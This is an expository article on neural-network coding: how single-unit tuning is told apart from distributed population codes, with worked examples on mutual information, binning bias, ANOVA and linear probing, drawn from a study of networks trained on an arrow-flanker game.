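# Single-unit information and population decoding: telling simple tuned codes from distributed codes in neural networks

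## Tuned units and distributed codes: what is being told apart

A neural network can represent a feature of its input, such as the direction of an arrow, in more than one way. It may contain units that each stand for one value of the feature, so that some become active for left-pointing arrows and others for right-pointing ones. Or it may spread the feature over many units, none of which changes much with the arrow, so that the direction can be read only from their joint pattern. Neuroscientists and cognitive scientists have argued for decades about which arrangement the brain uses. The same question arises for artificial networks, where researchers can record every unit exactly and still disagree about what kind of code they are looking at.

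### Units, activations and tuning

In *An image-computable model of speeded decision-making*, Jaffe, Santiago-Reyes and colleagues (2025) fitted neural networks to data from people playing Lost in Migration, an online game. The player sees several arrow-shaped birds and reports whether the central one (the target) points left, right, up or down, ignoring the birds around it (the flankers). The flankers can point a different way from the target, the flock comes in seven layouts, and the target can be almost anywhere in the window, so two images with the same correct answer can look quite different.

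A network of this kind processes an image in layers. Each layer computes new numbers from the previous layer's numbers, and each new number is the activation of a unit. Convolutional layers, which are common in image networks, slide small filters across the image. Each filter produces a map of values, called a channel, with high values wherever the filter's pattern occurs. Jaffe and colleagues kept only the highest value in each map, which turns each channel into a unit with one activation per image. Their networks have six convolutional layers with 64 to 256 channels each, followed by a layer of 1,024 ordinary units. They passed 5,000 fresh images through each trained network and made a table for every layer, with a row for each image and a column for each unit that responded to at least one image. Single-unit measures use one column at a time, while whole-layer measures use all the columns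 together.

A unit is tuned to a feature if its activation is reliably higher or lower for some values of the feature than for others. A tuning curve plots a neuron's firing against some property of the stimulus (Kriegeskorte and Wei, 2021, *Neural tuning and representational geometry*). The classic examples come from David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel, who showed edges to cats and found many neurons in the visual cortex whose firing depended on the edge's angle. A flat curve means that the neuron carries no information about the property. Even a sharply tuned neuron leaves some doubt about the angle, because it may respond equally to edges tilted by the same amount to either side of its preferred angle. Similarly, a unit in the arrow network that is active only for left-pointing targets does not distinguish among the other three directions.

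### Two extreme codes

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the units of a layer have the following average activations for the four target directions.

| Code | Unit | Left | Right | Up | Down |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple tuned | A | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Simple tuned | B | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Simple tuned | C | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Simple tuned | D | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.9 |
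| Distributed | E | 0.55 | 0.45 | 0.55 | 0.45 |
| Distributed | F | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| Distributed | G | 0.55 | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.55 |

Units A to D form a simple tuned code, in which each unit signals one value of the feature. In a real layer, separate groups of units may do this instead. When A is highly active, an observer can name the direction without checking the rest of the layer.

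Units E to G form a distributed code. E is slightly more active for left and up, F for left and right, and G for left and down. If moving the flock around the window shifts each unit by 0.3, E alone can't be used to tell a left arrow from a right one. Yet the sum of the three units averages 1.65 for left and 1.45 for every other direction. A layer with hundreds of such units could make that difference stand out, if the unrelated shifts do not push all the units the same way.

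Most real layers probably fall between tuned and distributed codes. The neuroscientists MacLean and Hatsopoulos describe population codes as a spectrum, with codes that add up neurons with their own tuning curves at one end. Jaffe and colleagues also used intermediate categories. Besides units that are more active for one direction than for the other three, they counted units that are less active for one direction and "complex" units whose activation depends on direction without a clear preference.

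The output layer of the arrow networks has a simple tuned code by design, with one output for each of the four possible responses. *Optimal localist and distributed coding of spatiotemporal spike patterns through STDP* (2018), a theoretical paper on how neurons can learn to detect patterns of spikes, makes the general point that supervised training imposes such a code on the last layer. Whether the earlier layers use a tuned or a distributed code is an open question.

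### Sparse codes and local codes

A distributed code need not be dense (have many units active at once), though people often confuse the two terms. Foldiak and Endres (2008), in *Sparse coding*, define the sparseness of a code as the average fraction of units strongly active at any one time. Local codes are at the low end, where each item has its own unit or small set of units and no unit is shared between items. Dense codes are at the other end, with about half of the units active for any item. Sparse distributed codes are in between, with a small set of active units for each item and overlap between the sets.

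The three codes differ greatly in how many items they can represent. With 100 units that are either on or off, a local code can represent at most 100 items, a code that switches on exactly five units at a time about 75 million, and a code with no limit on the number of active units about 10^30. Local codes are easy to read, and separately stored items do not interfere with each other. However, Foldiak and Endres note that with a local code, what a network learns about one item does not carry over to similar ones.

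When a layer represents only four directions, a local code need not be especially sparse. If the layer has four equal groups of units, each tuned to a different direction, the code is as local as possible, yet every image activates a quarter of the units. A distributed code could also activate a quarter of the units for each image, in overlapping sets. Finding that few units respond to an image therefore doesn't show whether each of them represents one thing.

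The word "sparse" can be confusing because some authors also apply it to a single unit that responds to few images. Foldiak and Endres call this selectivity, and it can differ from the sparseness of the layer. If all the units responded to the same one image in a hundred, each would be highly selective, but that image would activate the entire layer.

### Mixed selectivity

So far the units have depended only on direction, and everything else has been treated as a nuisance. In practice a unit often depends on several features that the analyst cares about, which is called mixed selectivity. Rigotti, Barak and colleagues (2013), in *The importance of mixed selectivity in complex cognitive tasks*, described it in the prefrontal cortex, where single neurons are tuned to mixtures of task aspects. It also occurs in artificial networks. In *A geometric framework for understanding dynamic information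 integration in context-dependent computation*, about a fifth of the units in a trained recurrent network (one that feeds its activity back into itself) responded to both the rule in force and the sensory stimulus.

*Using fMRI to examine nonlinear mixed selectivity tuning to task and category* distinguishes three kinds of selectivity. In pure selectivity, a neuron's response depends on one variable. In linear mixing, the effects of several variables add up. In nonlinear mixing, the response to a combination is not the sum of the responses to its parts. For example, an arrow unit mixes linearly if its activity rises by 0.2 for a left target, by 0.3 for a cross-shaped flock, and by 0.5 for both together. It mixes nonlinearly if its activity rises only for a left target in a cross-shaped flock.

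Nonlinear mixing makes more readouts possible. For example, a later layer might need to respond to "left in a cross" and "right in a line", but not to "left in a line" or "right in a cross". No weighted sum of pure units, or of linearly mixed ones, can do this, but a weighted sum of units that respond to specific combinations can do it easily.

Mixed selectivity and distributed codes often occur together, but mixed selectivity doesn't show that a code is distributed. Vaccari, Diomedi and colleagues (2022), in *New insights on single-neuron selectivity in the era of population-level approaches*, describe populations in which each neuron mixes features in its own proportions, so that the neurons do not fall into types and the information is spread across the network. But a "grandmother cell", the imagined neuron that fires for one's grandmother and nothing else, is also a nonlinear mixer, since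 it responds to a conjunction of features and to none of them separately, and it is the most local code anyone has proposed.

Vaccari and colleagues caution that a neuron that looks selective may be a mixed neuron that nobody has tested with enough other features. They also caution that whether a neuron counts as mixed depends partly on how the experimenter defines the variables. For example, a neuron that encodes position is "selective" if position is treated as one variable, but "mixed" if the horizontal and vertical coordinates are treated as two.

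### Two meanings of "direction"

In the arrow example, "direction" can mean two things. A directionally tuned unit is most active when the target points a particular way in the picture, such as left. Interpretability researchers, who study what goes on inside artificial networks, also speak of directions in activation space, which have nothing to do with where anything points. If each unit is one axis of a space, a layer's activations for one image are a point in that space, and an activation-space direction is a weighted combination of units. Adding E, F and G with equal weights, as above, amounts to measuring how far the point lies along one such direction.

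Jaffe and colleagues use "direction" in both senses. They trained a classifier to recognise each of the four target directions from a layer's activations. Each classifier yields a "decoding vector" with one weight per unit, so each target direction has a corresponding direction in activation space. The vector for "left" can put all its weight on the left units in a simple tuned code, but has to spread its weight over many units in a distributed code.

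Kriegeskorte and Wei describe a single neuron's tuning as the projection of the population's response patterns onto that neuron's axis. Other sets of axes could span the same space and leave every distance between the patterns unchanged. We therefore cannot tell from the distances alone whether the information that separates two stimuli lies in a few selective neurons or is spread thinly over many.

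### How the debate developed

The population view is old. The physiologist Charles Sherrington spoke of a "million-fold democracy", which *Toward Reflective Spiking Neural Networks Exploiting Memristive Devices* explains as the idea that behaviour results from the joint activity of millions of neurons. But what Vaccari and colleagues call the neuron doctrine shaped much of later neuroscience. It treated the single neuron as the functional unit of the nervous system, and so assumed that a population divides into groups of specialized neurons.

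Grandmother cells are the most extreme version of this view. *An extension of the localist representation theory* (Roy, 2013) traces the idea to Jerzy Konorski, who predicted single neurons for complex things such as faces and hands, and the nickname to Jerry Lettvin in 1969. The idea revived when researchers found neurons in human patients that responded to very different pictures of one person, most famously the actress Jennifer Aniston. According to *The Value of Failure in Science*, science writers soon connected these neurons with grandmother cells, but Rodrigo Quian Quiroga, whose group recorded them, did not accept that they were grandmother cells in the original sense.

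Better equipment let experimenters record many neurons at once, and populations became the main object of study in much of the field. One experiment that Vaccari and colleagues review closely resembles the situation in artificial networks. Raposo and colleagues recorded from the parietal cortex of rats that judged the rate of flashes or clicks. Few neurons responded purely to the choice or purely to the type of stimulus, yet a linear classifier could easily decode the population.

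Cognitive scientists had by then drawn the distinction in terms of meaning. *A theory of the brain* (Roy, 2012) collects their definitions. In a distributed representation, a pattern over several neurons represents a concept, and each neuron helps represent more than one concept. In a localist representation, each neuron represents a single concept by itself. Simon Thorpe wrote in 1995 that with distributed coding, "individual units cannot be interpreted without knowing the state of other units". Jeffrey Elman made much the same point about the hidden units in artificial networks.

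Roy argues that only this last point, whether a unit has a meaning by itself, separates the two. His example is a 1981 model of reading by James McClelland and David Rumelhart, with units for letters and units for words. The unit for T stands for T whatever the other units are doing, so the model is localist on his view, even though it sounds distributed because each word involves several letter units and each letter unit serves many words. Roy also allows several units to stand for the same concept, so a hundred redundant "left" units would still be localist.

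This clarification helps because it makes "local" relative to a feature, so the same layer can be local for letters and distributed for words. It is less useful for trained networks, whose units come without labels. McClelland and Rumelhart labeled their units when they built the model, but researchers studying a trained network have to measure its units to find out whether any label fits.

### What depends on the answer

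If the arrow network uses a simple tuned code, its individual units can help explain how it works. A researcher could label a group of units "left", monitor its activity to tell whether the network represents the arrow as pointing left, and silence it, expecting performance to drop most on left-pointing targets. *Localist LLMs with Recruitment Learning* (2025), which proposes language models with units dedicated to particular concepts, presents this kind of direct inspection and manipulation as the appeal of local codes.

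If the code is distributed, the same steps can mislead. A label on one unit would describe a small part of what the unit does, silencing it might change almost nothing, and a stronger edit could disturb other features that depend on the same units. Researchers would instead have to work with combinations of units, especially under superposition, where a layer represents more features than it has units. *Multilevel Interpretability Of Artificial Neural Networks* (2024) describes interpretability research as already moving from single neurons to groups, as neuroscience did earlier. It also repeats a warning from neuroscience that being able to decode information from a population may not show that the population uses it.

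Whether to study single units or combinations of them therefore depends on which code a layer uses. Jaffe and colleagues inferred that a layer represents a feature with a distributed code, rather than with separate groups of tuned units, when a classifier can still read the feature almost perfectly from the whole layer but the average information that single units carry about it is low or falling.

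## Measuring how much one unit says about a feature

To find the average information per unit, researchers take the table of activations one column at a time, work out how much each unit's activation reveals about the feature, and average the results. Jaffe and colleagues did this for target direction as follows:

1. They started from each layer's table of activations, recorded just after the step that replaces negative values with zero (the "ReLU").
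2. They kept only incongruent images, in which the flankers point a different way from the target. That left roughly 2,500 of the 5,000. In congruent images, a unit that follows the flankers would seem to follow the target.
3. They sorted each unit's activations into ten bins.
4. They counted how often each bin occurred with each target direction, which gives a joint table of ten rows and four columns for every unit.
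5. They calculated the mutual information from each table, divided it by the entropy of the target direction, and averaged over the layer's units.

The division follows Muratore, Tafazoli and colleagues (2022), in *Prune and distill*, who compared an image network with the visual cortex of rats.

### Entropy and mutual information

Entropy measures uncertainty in bits, where one bit is the uncertainty of a fair coin toss. For a feature Y whose values y have probabilities p(y), it is

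H(Y) = −Σ p(y) log₂ p(y).

Four equally likely directions have an entropy of 2 bits, since two yes-or-no questions are enough to identify one of them. The mutual information between a unit's binned activation X and the feature is

I(X;Y) = Σ p(x,y) log₂ [ p(x,y) / (p(x) p(y)) ],

where p(x,y) is the fraction of images that fall in bin x and have feature value y. If the activation doesn't depend on the feature, p(x,y) equals p(x)p(y) in every cell of the table, every logarithm is zero, and so is the information. The formula also equals H(Y) minus the average uncertainty about the feature that remains for an observer who knows the activation, which is often the easier way to work it out.

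Suppose that a unit switches on for every left-pointing target and stays off otherwise. It is on a quarter of the time, and then no uncertainty about the direction remains. The rest of the time, three directions are still possible, which leaves log₂ 3, or 1.58 bits. The average remaining uncertainty is 0.75 × 1.58 = 1.19 bits, so this perfect detector for one direction carries 2 − 1.19 = 0.81 bits, or 0.41 of the 2-bit maximum.

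A unit with four activation levels, one for each direction, carries all 2 bits and scores 1.0, but it is not a detector for any direction. A later unit that applied a threshold to its activation could pick out the direction with the highest level or the one with the lowest, but neither of the two in between.

Real units are usually much noisier. For example, a unit might be active on 60% of left-pointing targets and 20% of the others. Such a unit is active on 30% of all images, and half of those show a left-pointing target, so its activity raises the probability of "left" from 25% to 50%. When it is silent, the probability drops to 14%. The unit carries only 0.097 bits, or 0.049 after normalisation, even though its preference for "left" looks clear.

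A unit can thus be informative without preferring one direction. A unit that is active only for left and up carries one bit, more than the perfect left detector. If a second unit is active only for left and down, the pair identifies every direction. This small distributed code has an average score of 0.5, higher than the 0.41 of a layer of only perfect detectors.

Dividing by the entropy puts features with different numbers of values on a scale from 0 to 1 but does not make their scores fully comparable. A perfect detector for one of the seven flock layouts would score 0.21 if the layouts were equally common, about half the score of a perfect detector for one of the four directions.

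### Choosing the bins

An activation can take any value from zero upwards, so we group the values into bins before calculating the information. Binning cannot add information about the feature, but it can remove some, and using too few bins removes a lot. With two bins, no unit can score more than 1 bit, so the four-level unit above would lose at least half of its score.

The position of the bin edges matters too. Muratore and colleagues used 20 bins of equal width. Tafazoli and colleagues (2017), in *Emergence of transformation-tolerant representations of visual objects in rat lateral extrastriate cortex*, used three bins with equal numbers of responses and set the edges separately for each neuron. Jaffe and colleagues describe their ten bins as "equally-sized", which could mean equal in width or in number of responses.

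Bins of equal width and bins with equal numbers of images can give very different results. A unit's activation might be about 0.8 for left-pointing targets and about 0.2 for the rest, except for one odd image that drives it to 10. Ten equal-width bins would each be about 1 wide, so all the other images would land in the lowest bin and a nearly perfect detector would score close to zero. Bins with equal numbers of images would mostly keep the two levels apart. But after the ReLU, a unit may be exactly zero on a large share of the images, and no choice of bin edges can split identical values into equal groups.

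### Bias from a limited number of images

With a limited number of images, the estimate is too high on average. Even if a unit's activity is unrelated to the arrow, it will by chance fall in some bins slightly more often when the target points left, and the calculation counts these chance differences as information. Lorenz, Engel and colleagues (2026) point out in *Sampling bias corrections for discrete and Gaussian partial information decompositions* that averaging over units reduces the random scatter but not this bias. The bias grows with the number of bins, shrinks with the number of samples, and is larger when the true information is low.

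Ince, Schultz and Panzeri (2015), in *Estimating Information-Theoretic Quantities*, give an approximate formula for it:

bias ≈ [ Σ (Rₛ − 1) − (R − 1) ] / (2N ln 2).

Here N is the number of images, R is the number of bins the unit's response can fall into, and Rₛ is the number it can fall into when the feature has value s. The sum runs over the values of the feature. The Panzeri-Treves correction subtracts this amount from the estimate.

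With ten bins, four directions and 2,500 images, and if every bin can occur with every direction, the numerator is 4 × 9 − 9 = 27. The bias is then about 0.008 bits, or 0.004 after normalisation, which is small compared with the 0.097 bits of the noisy unit above. Jaffe and colleagues describe no correction, but one would probably have changed little. The bias is also larger when the true information is low, so it would tend to make a fall in information between layers look smaller rather than create one.

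Muratore and colleagues had more reason to apply the correction, and they did apply it. They used 1,500 images, with 20 bins for the activation and 20 for image properties such as brightness. If all 400 combinations can occur, the formula gives a bias of about 0.17 bits. This figure is rough, because the formula assumes that every possible combination occurs many times, and 1,500 images give an average of fewer than four images per combination. In a simulation by Ince and colleagues, the bias became negligible once the number of trials per stimulus was at least 32 times the number of possible responses. That ratio is about 60 for target direction in the arrow networks.

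Another way to correct the bias is to shuffle the labels. *Adaptation towards scale-free dynamics improves cortical stimulus discrimination* (2017), a study of cortical recordings, recalculated the information with the stimuli in random order, which destroys any real relationship, and subtracted the result from the original estimate. This slightly underestimates the information when the true value is high. Ince and colleagues add that corrections make estimates more variable, so researchers who only want to know whether a unit carries any information have a better chance of detecting it with the uncorrected value.

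### Averaging over units

Two very different layers can have the same mean score across units. Suppose that 12 of a layer's 100 units are perfect detectors, three for each direction, and the other 88 are unrelated to direction. The mean score is 0.049. A layer of 100 noisy units has the same mean if each unit is active on 60% of images with its preferred direction and 20% of other images. A researcher could find and label the simple tuned code in the first layer, but no unit in the second is reliable on its own.

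The maximum score separates these two layers, at 0.41 against 0.049. But it depends on a single unit, and a layer of 1,024 units is more likely to contain a high-scoring unit than a layer of 64. The median, which Tafazoli and colleagues reported for neurons, would be zero in the first layer, so it would not reveal the detectors. A histogram of all the scores in each layer avoids these problems and takes little extra work.

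Leaving units that never respond out of the table also affects the mean. A unit that responds to only three of 5,000 images still counts, and it lowers the mean. If one layer has many more of these rarely active units than another, their means can differ even if their useful units are equally informative.

### Taking the maximum over the image

Jaffe and colleagues reduced each channel to its highest value, which discards where in the image that value occurred. This makes sense when the target can be almost anywhere, but it can confuse the target with flankers when the image contains both. Suppose a channel responds perfectly to left-pointing birds, wherever they are. In an incongruent image, its maximum is equally high whether the target or the flankers point left. If all combinations of different directions are equally common, the channel is "on" for every left-pointing target and for a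 third of the others. It then carries 0.31 bits about the target, instead of the 0.81 it would carry without flankers, and it also carries 0.31 bits about the flankers.

The network still has the whole map, and its later layers can use the position of the response to work out which bird is in the middle. A low score may therefore result from reducing the map to one number rather than from the channel itself. Muratore and colleagues avoided this reduction by treating each position in a channel as a separate unit and relating it to the image patch it receives. That works for properties of a patch, such as its contrast, but is harder to apply to a target that moves around.

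### Whether binned values measure information

A more basic objection came from a debate about how much information hidden layers carry about the network's whole input. Several researchers had tracked this during training by binning activations, and some reported that layers first gain information about the input and then lose it. Saxe, Bansal and colleagues (2019) argued in *On the information bottleneck theory of deep learning* that this rise and fall largely reflects the method. A deterministic network, one without internal noise, always produces the same activations for the same image. If activations can take any value, arbitrarily small differences between them can distinguish images, so the true information about a continuous input is generally infinite.

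If the inputs instead come from a finite list, the true information is usually constant. *Estimating Information Flow in Deep Neural Networks* (Goldfeld, van den Berg and colleagues, 2018) illustrated this with a network that had 4,096 possible inputs. As the researchers made the bins smaller, their information estimates approached the entropy of the input list at every stage of training. They concluded that the rises and falls seen with larger bins show how tightly the activations cluster. Saxe and colleagues compare binning to adding noise that the network does not have, which makes the choice of bins "somewhat arbitrary".

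Saxe and colleagues showed this effect in a single unit. When the unit squashes its input into the range from −1 to 1, increasing its weight first raises the binned information, then lowers it to about 1 bit because nearly all activations end up near −1 or 1. With a ReLU unit, the binned information keeps rising as the weight increases.

The objection is weaker for a feature with a few distinct values. Geiger (2020) notes in *On Information Plane Analyses of Neural Network Classifiers* that information about such a feature is always finite, and that suitable bins and enough data can give a good estimate of it. Information about target direction can't exceed 2 bits.

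Part of the problem remains if a unit's activation is different for each of the 2,500 images, because the exact activation then identifies the image and therefore the direction. Within that set, every such unit carries the full 2 bits about direction, whether or not it is tuned. These units differ in measured information only when the bins group similar activations. With an endless supply of images, many would share almost the same activation, and a single unit's information could settle well below 2 bits. But a whole layer may still preserve enough detail to identify each image. If an early layer does, it carries all the information about direction, even if no simple classifier can read the direction from it.

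The ten-bin score is therefore best understood as a measure of how well an observer could tell the direction from one unit's activation, read in ten steps. The network's later layers may rely on finer or coarser differences. Repeating the analysis with, say, 5, 10 and 20 bins of both kinds would show whether a trend across layers depends on the choice of bins.

Some researchers instead change the network so that its information is well defined. Goldfeld and colleagues added random noise to every hidden unit, both in training and in use. In a network that reads handwritten digits, the average number of errors was 50 without noise, 51 at a noise level of 0.1, and about 2,200 at 0.5. Ehrlich, Schneider and colleagues (2022), in *A Measure of the Complexity of Neural Representations*, used networks whose activations can take only a few values, so the coarse steps are part of the network rather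 than imposed by the analyst.

Nothnagel and Geiger (2026), in *Information Plane Analysis of Binary Neural Networks*, went further and allowed each unit only two values, on and off. Their work also shows why researchers can't just replace the average over units with the information in the whole layer. A layer of d on/off units has 2^d possible patterns, and with 10,000 images they consider estimates reliable only up to about ten units. In much larger layers, nearly every image produces its own pattern, and the estimated entropy approaches log₂ of the number of images, whatever the layer represents. The convolutional layers of the arrow networks have at least 64 channels, so a classifier is a more practical way to measure the information in the whole layer, including information available only from several units together.

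### Why the average can rise and fall with depth

Average single-unit information can go up in one layer and down in the next without violating the data processing inequality, which applies here to whole layers. The theorem implies that if each layer depends only on the one before it, a later layer as a whole cannot carry more information about the feature than an earlier one. Muratore and colleagues note that a single-unit estimate is "not bound by the data processing inequality".

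The average can rise because one unit can combine many units from the previous layer. In the earlier example, the responses of units E, F and G each differed only slightly between directions. If a unit in the next layer added up hundreds of units like them, it could respond clearly to left-pointing targets even though none of its inputs did. This would raise the average without adding any new information. The average can also fall without any information being lost. If each unit in the next layer mixed the outputs of four perfect detectors with signals about the flock's position, in different proportions, every unit could become less informative about direction while the layer kept all the information.

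Estimates for whole layers can also break the rule, because the theorem applies to the true values, not binned ones. Geiger describes a network in which a narrow layer seemed, throughout training, to carry less information about the input than the wider layer after it. This happened because the wider layer had more combinations of bins in which to place the images.

### Variance explained

Analysis of variance (ANOVA) measures tuning without bins. It groups a unit's activations by direction and compares the differences between the group averages with the variation inside each group. The effect size, r², is the share of the unit's total variance explained by differences between the group averages. It is 0 if all the averages are equal and 1 if the activation depends on direction alone.

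ANOVA also provides a significance test, but a statistically significant effect can be small. Parde, Hill and colleagues (2020), in *Single Unit Status in Deep Convolutional Neural Network Codes for Face Identification*, tested the 512 units in the top layer of a face-recognition network on 22,357 images. The activations of 71.5% of the units differed significantly between male and female faces, even at a strict threshold that accounted for the 512 tests. Yet gender explained only 0.45% of a unit's variance on average, and 4.1% at most. With so many images, even a tiny difference can be significant.

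Variance explained is also biased upward. For a unit unrelated to the feature, its expected value is about (k − 1)/(N − 1), where k is the number of groups and N is the number of images. This is only about 0.001 for four directions and 2,500 images, but it is much higher when there are many groups with few images in each. For the 3,531 people in Parde and colleagues' images, it is about 0.16.

### Sorting units by preference

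Neither measure shows which direction a unit prefers, so Jaffe and colleagues also sorted units into the three types mentioned earlier. They ran an ANOVA on each unit and treated it as modulated by direction if the p-value was below 0.001. They then compared the directions in pairs using Tukey's test, which corrects for the number of comparisons. A unit is selective (+) if its activation is significantly higher for one direction than for each of the other three, and selective (−) if it is significantly lower for one direction than for each of the others. If a unit meets both conditions, a further test compares the sizes of the two effects, and the significantly larger one decides the label. A modulated unit is complex if it meets neither condition, or if it meets both and neither effect is significantly larger.

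The table below shows all three measures for invented units, assuming 2,500 images and equally common directions. The last unit has a medium activation for left-pointing targets and a randomly high or low activation for other directions, so its average activation is the same for every direction.

| Unit | Information (bits) | Normalised | Variance explained | Type |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| On for left only | 0.81 | 0.41 | 1.00 | selective (+) |
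| Off for left only | 0.81 | 0.41 | 1.00 | selective (−) |
| On for left and up | 1.00 | 0.50 | 1.00 | complex |
| Four evenly spaced levels | 2.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | complex |
| On for 60% of left, 20% of others | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.14 | selective (+) |
| Medium for left, otherwise high or low | 0.81 | 0.41 | 0.00 | not modulated |

ANOVA misses the last unit entirely because it compares only averages, whereas mutual information can detect any kind of dependence. But variance explained is 1 for a perfect detector, which makes it easier to interpret as a measure of how closely a unit follows direction.

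The sorting rule separates units that prefer one direction from units that don't, but it does not measure how strong the preference is. The perfect detector and the noisy unit are both selective (+), although the detector carries eight times as much information. Complex units vary even more. With 2,500 images, a unit can pass the first test even when direction explains less than 1% of its variance, and it is labeled complex if no single direction stands out. The four-level unit, which identifies the direction every time, gets the same label. A growing share of complex units could therefore mean that units are becoming either more or less informative about direction, and their information scores are needed to tell which.

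## Measuring what the whole layer says

To find out how well all the units of a layer identify a feature together, researchers train a decoder, a classifier that takes the layer's activations for one image and guesses the feature. Jaffe and colleagues decoded target direction from the same tables of activations as before, again using only incongruent images:

1. They rescaled each unit's activations to a mean of zero and a variance of one.
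2. They split the images into a training set and a test set.
3. On the training set, they fitted four linear support vector machines, one for each direction. Each learned to separate its own direction from the other three ("one-versus-rest").
4. For each test image, they took the direction whose classifier gave the highest score as the decoder's answer.
5. They calculated the share of correct answers.

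The classifier for direction k gives each image the score

s_k = w_k · x + b_k,

where x is the list of rescaled activations, w_k holds one weight per unit (the "decoding vector" mentioned earlier) and b_k is a constant. The training procedure searches for weights that give images of direction k a score of at least 1 and all other images a score of at most −1. It penalises images that fall short, and it also penalises large weights. Because of the penalty on weights, a unit with small activations would have little influence if nobody rescaled it. But rescaling also magnifies units that rarely respond. If a unit is equally active on three of 2,500 images and silent on the rest, those three end up about 29 standard deviations above its mean.

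The decoder was right on 27% of test images in the first layer and at least 97% by the fourth.

### Why the decoder is linear

Kriegeskorte and Wei describe a linear decoder as a simple readout that a downstream neuron could plausibly perform. The same reasoning applies to artificial networks, where a unit computes a weighted sum of the previous layer's activations and then applies the ReLU. Linear decoding therefore shows roughly what information the next layer could extract in one step, though not whether it does. The match is looser for convolutional layers, because the next layer receives whole maps rather than their highest values.

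A nonlinear decoder can find information that a linear one misses. The last unit in the table above had a medium activation for left-pointing targets and a randomly high or low one for the rest. A linear decoder using only this unit would score 25%. A nonlinear decoder could score 50% by identifying every left-pointing target and guessing among the other three directions.

A flexible decoder can do computation that we would then wrongly credit to the network. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, note that if a representation loses no information, a sufficiently expressive classifier with enough training data can learn any task from it. In the extreme case, we could use a whole trained arrow network as the decoder and read the target direction from raw pixels. The 27% in the first layer therefore shows only that a linear decoder can't read the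 direction from the channels' highest values.

### Chance and confounded features

With four equally common directions, a decoder that ignores the activations is right 25% of the time. If one class is more common, always guessing that class does better, so researchers often use the share of the largest class as the baseline. Even that baseline can be too easy to beat. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) used probes, the interpretability term for such decoders, to predict whether a language model's answers were correct. For one group of questions, most of the probe's lead over the largest-class baseline disappeared when it was compared instead with a classifier that used only features of the prompt.

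The flankers are the obvious confound in the arrow task. If half of the images were congruent, a decoder that only reported the flankers' direction would score 50%. Jaffe and colleagues removed this advantage by dropping the congruent images, but a smaller one remains. A decoder that detects only the flankers' direction can rule it out and guess among the other three, which gives a score of 33%. This can't explain a score of 97%, but a layer that scores 33% might not represent the target at all. If all 16 combinations of target and flanker direction were equally common, the flankers would give no information about the target.

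Confounds are harder to avoid in photographs. Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke (2025), in *Probing the Probes*, trained linear probes to detect 148 kinds of object from the activations of an image network. For each kind, they then trained a second probe only on images without the object, to tell those the first probe had wrongly accepted from the rest. Although the second probes never saw the object in training, they detected it with 74% accuracy on average, compared with 81% for the first probes. Much of the first probes' accuracy therefore probably came from things that tend to appear with the object. Testing on new images does not reveal this if they contain the same associations.

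Testing a probe on data from a different source can reveal whether it relies on surface differences in the text. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) trained probes to recognise unsafe prompts, then tested them on prompts that other researchers had written using a different method. The probes' advantage over a text-only classifier shrank. *Excess Separability* (2026) recommends comparing a probe with both the strongest possible classifier based on surface differences and a probe trained on random labels.

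### Many units and few images

The more units a layer has, the easier it is to separate images by any labels, including meaningless ones. Thomas Cover quantified this in a 1965 theorem, which *Understanding the Nature of Generative AI as Threshold Logic in High-Dimensional Space* (2026) applies to neural networks. If the activations have no special alignment, a linear classifier that reads d units can reproduce every two-way labelling of d + 1 images, and half of all labellings of 2(d + 1) images. These limits are 65 and 130 images for 64 units, and 1,025 and 2,050 images for 1,024 units. A decoder trained on the arrow network's last-layer activations for 2,000 images could therefore probably fit random two-way labels without error.

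Accuracy on the training data is therefore almost useless in wide layers. *RAPTOR* (2026) tested linear classifiers on six text datasets in each of 28 layers of a language model, and the classifiers separated the training data perfectly in 152 of the 168 cases. The ordinary probes of Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues also made no errors on their 100 training images for any of the 148 objects, but scored 81% on new images.

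Testing on new images prevents this inflation, but having too few training images can make a layer look worse than it is. *Before the Choice* (2026) tested its probes of a language model on a positive control, where they should have succeeded. Their score rose from 0.39 to 0.62 and then 0.75 as the number of training cases grew from about 218 to 421 and 852. A failed probe is therefore weak evidence unless the researchers know that it could have detected the feature. *When and Why Do Linear Bias Probes Fail?* (2026) develops this point into a formal threshold. Plotting a decoder's accuracy against the number of training images is an easy way to see whether more images would help.

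### Decoders that learn the task themselves

Hewitt and Liang were concerned that a probe might memorise the answers instead of finding them in the representation. They trained probes to identify a word's part of speech from its activations in ELMo, a language model. They also trained probes on a control task, which gives each word in the vocabulary a random tag that stays the same wherever the word occurs. Because the tags are random, a probe can predict them only by recognising the word and memorising its tag. Hewitt and Liang define selectivity as accuracy on the part-of-speech task minus accuracy on the control task.

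| Probe | Part of speech | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The probes are almost equally accurate on the real task, but the large nonlinear one can memorise nearly all the random tags. Its high accuracy on the real task is therefore weaker evidence about what ELMo encodes.

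*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects to selectivity as a criterion because it favours probes that are bad at memorising, and argues that a more complex, more accurate probe is less likely to mislead researchers about what a model has learned. It proposes control functions instead, but Belinkov's survey *Probing Classifiers* (2021) reports that these are almost equivalent to control tasks. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) found a different problem, that accuracy on a control task depends on the representation as well as on the probe. This accuracy dropped substantially when the probes read a model with random weights.

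Accuracy and selectivity can rank layers differently. A linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but less selective (26.0 against 31.4). Hewitt and Liang suggest that individual words are easier to recognise from the first layer, which may explain its small lead in accuracy.

The arrow images have no counterpart to a recurring word. If every image had its own random label, a decoder could learn nothing that applied to new images, and it would score 25% in any layer. A useful control must therefore attach the random labels to something that recurs. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) did this for probes that predicted whether transplanting a hidden state from a language model's written reasoning would succeed. States from early in the reasoning succeeded more often, so a probe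 could do well using only a state's position. One control gave all states at the same position a single random label, and another shuffled the real labels among states at the same position. For the arrow networks, we could similarly assign a random direction to each combination of layout and screen region.

### Layers of different width

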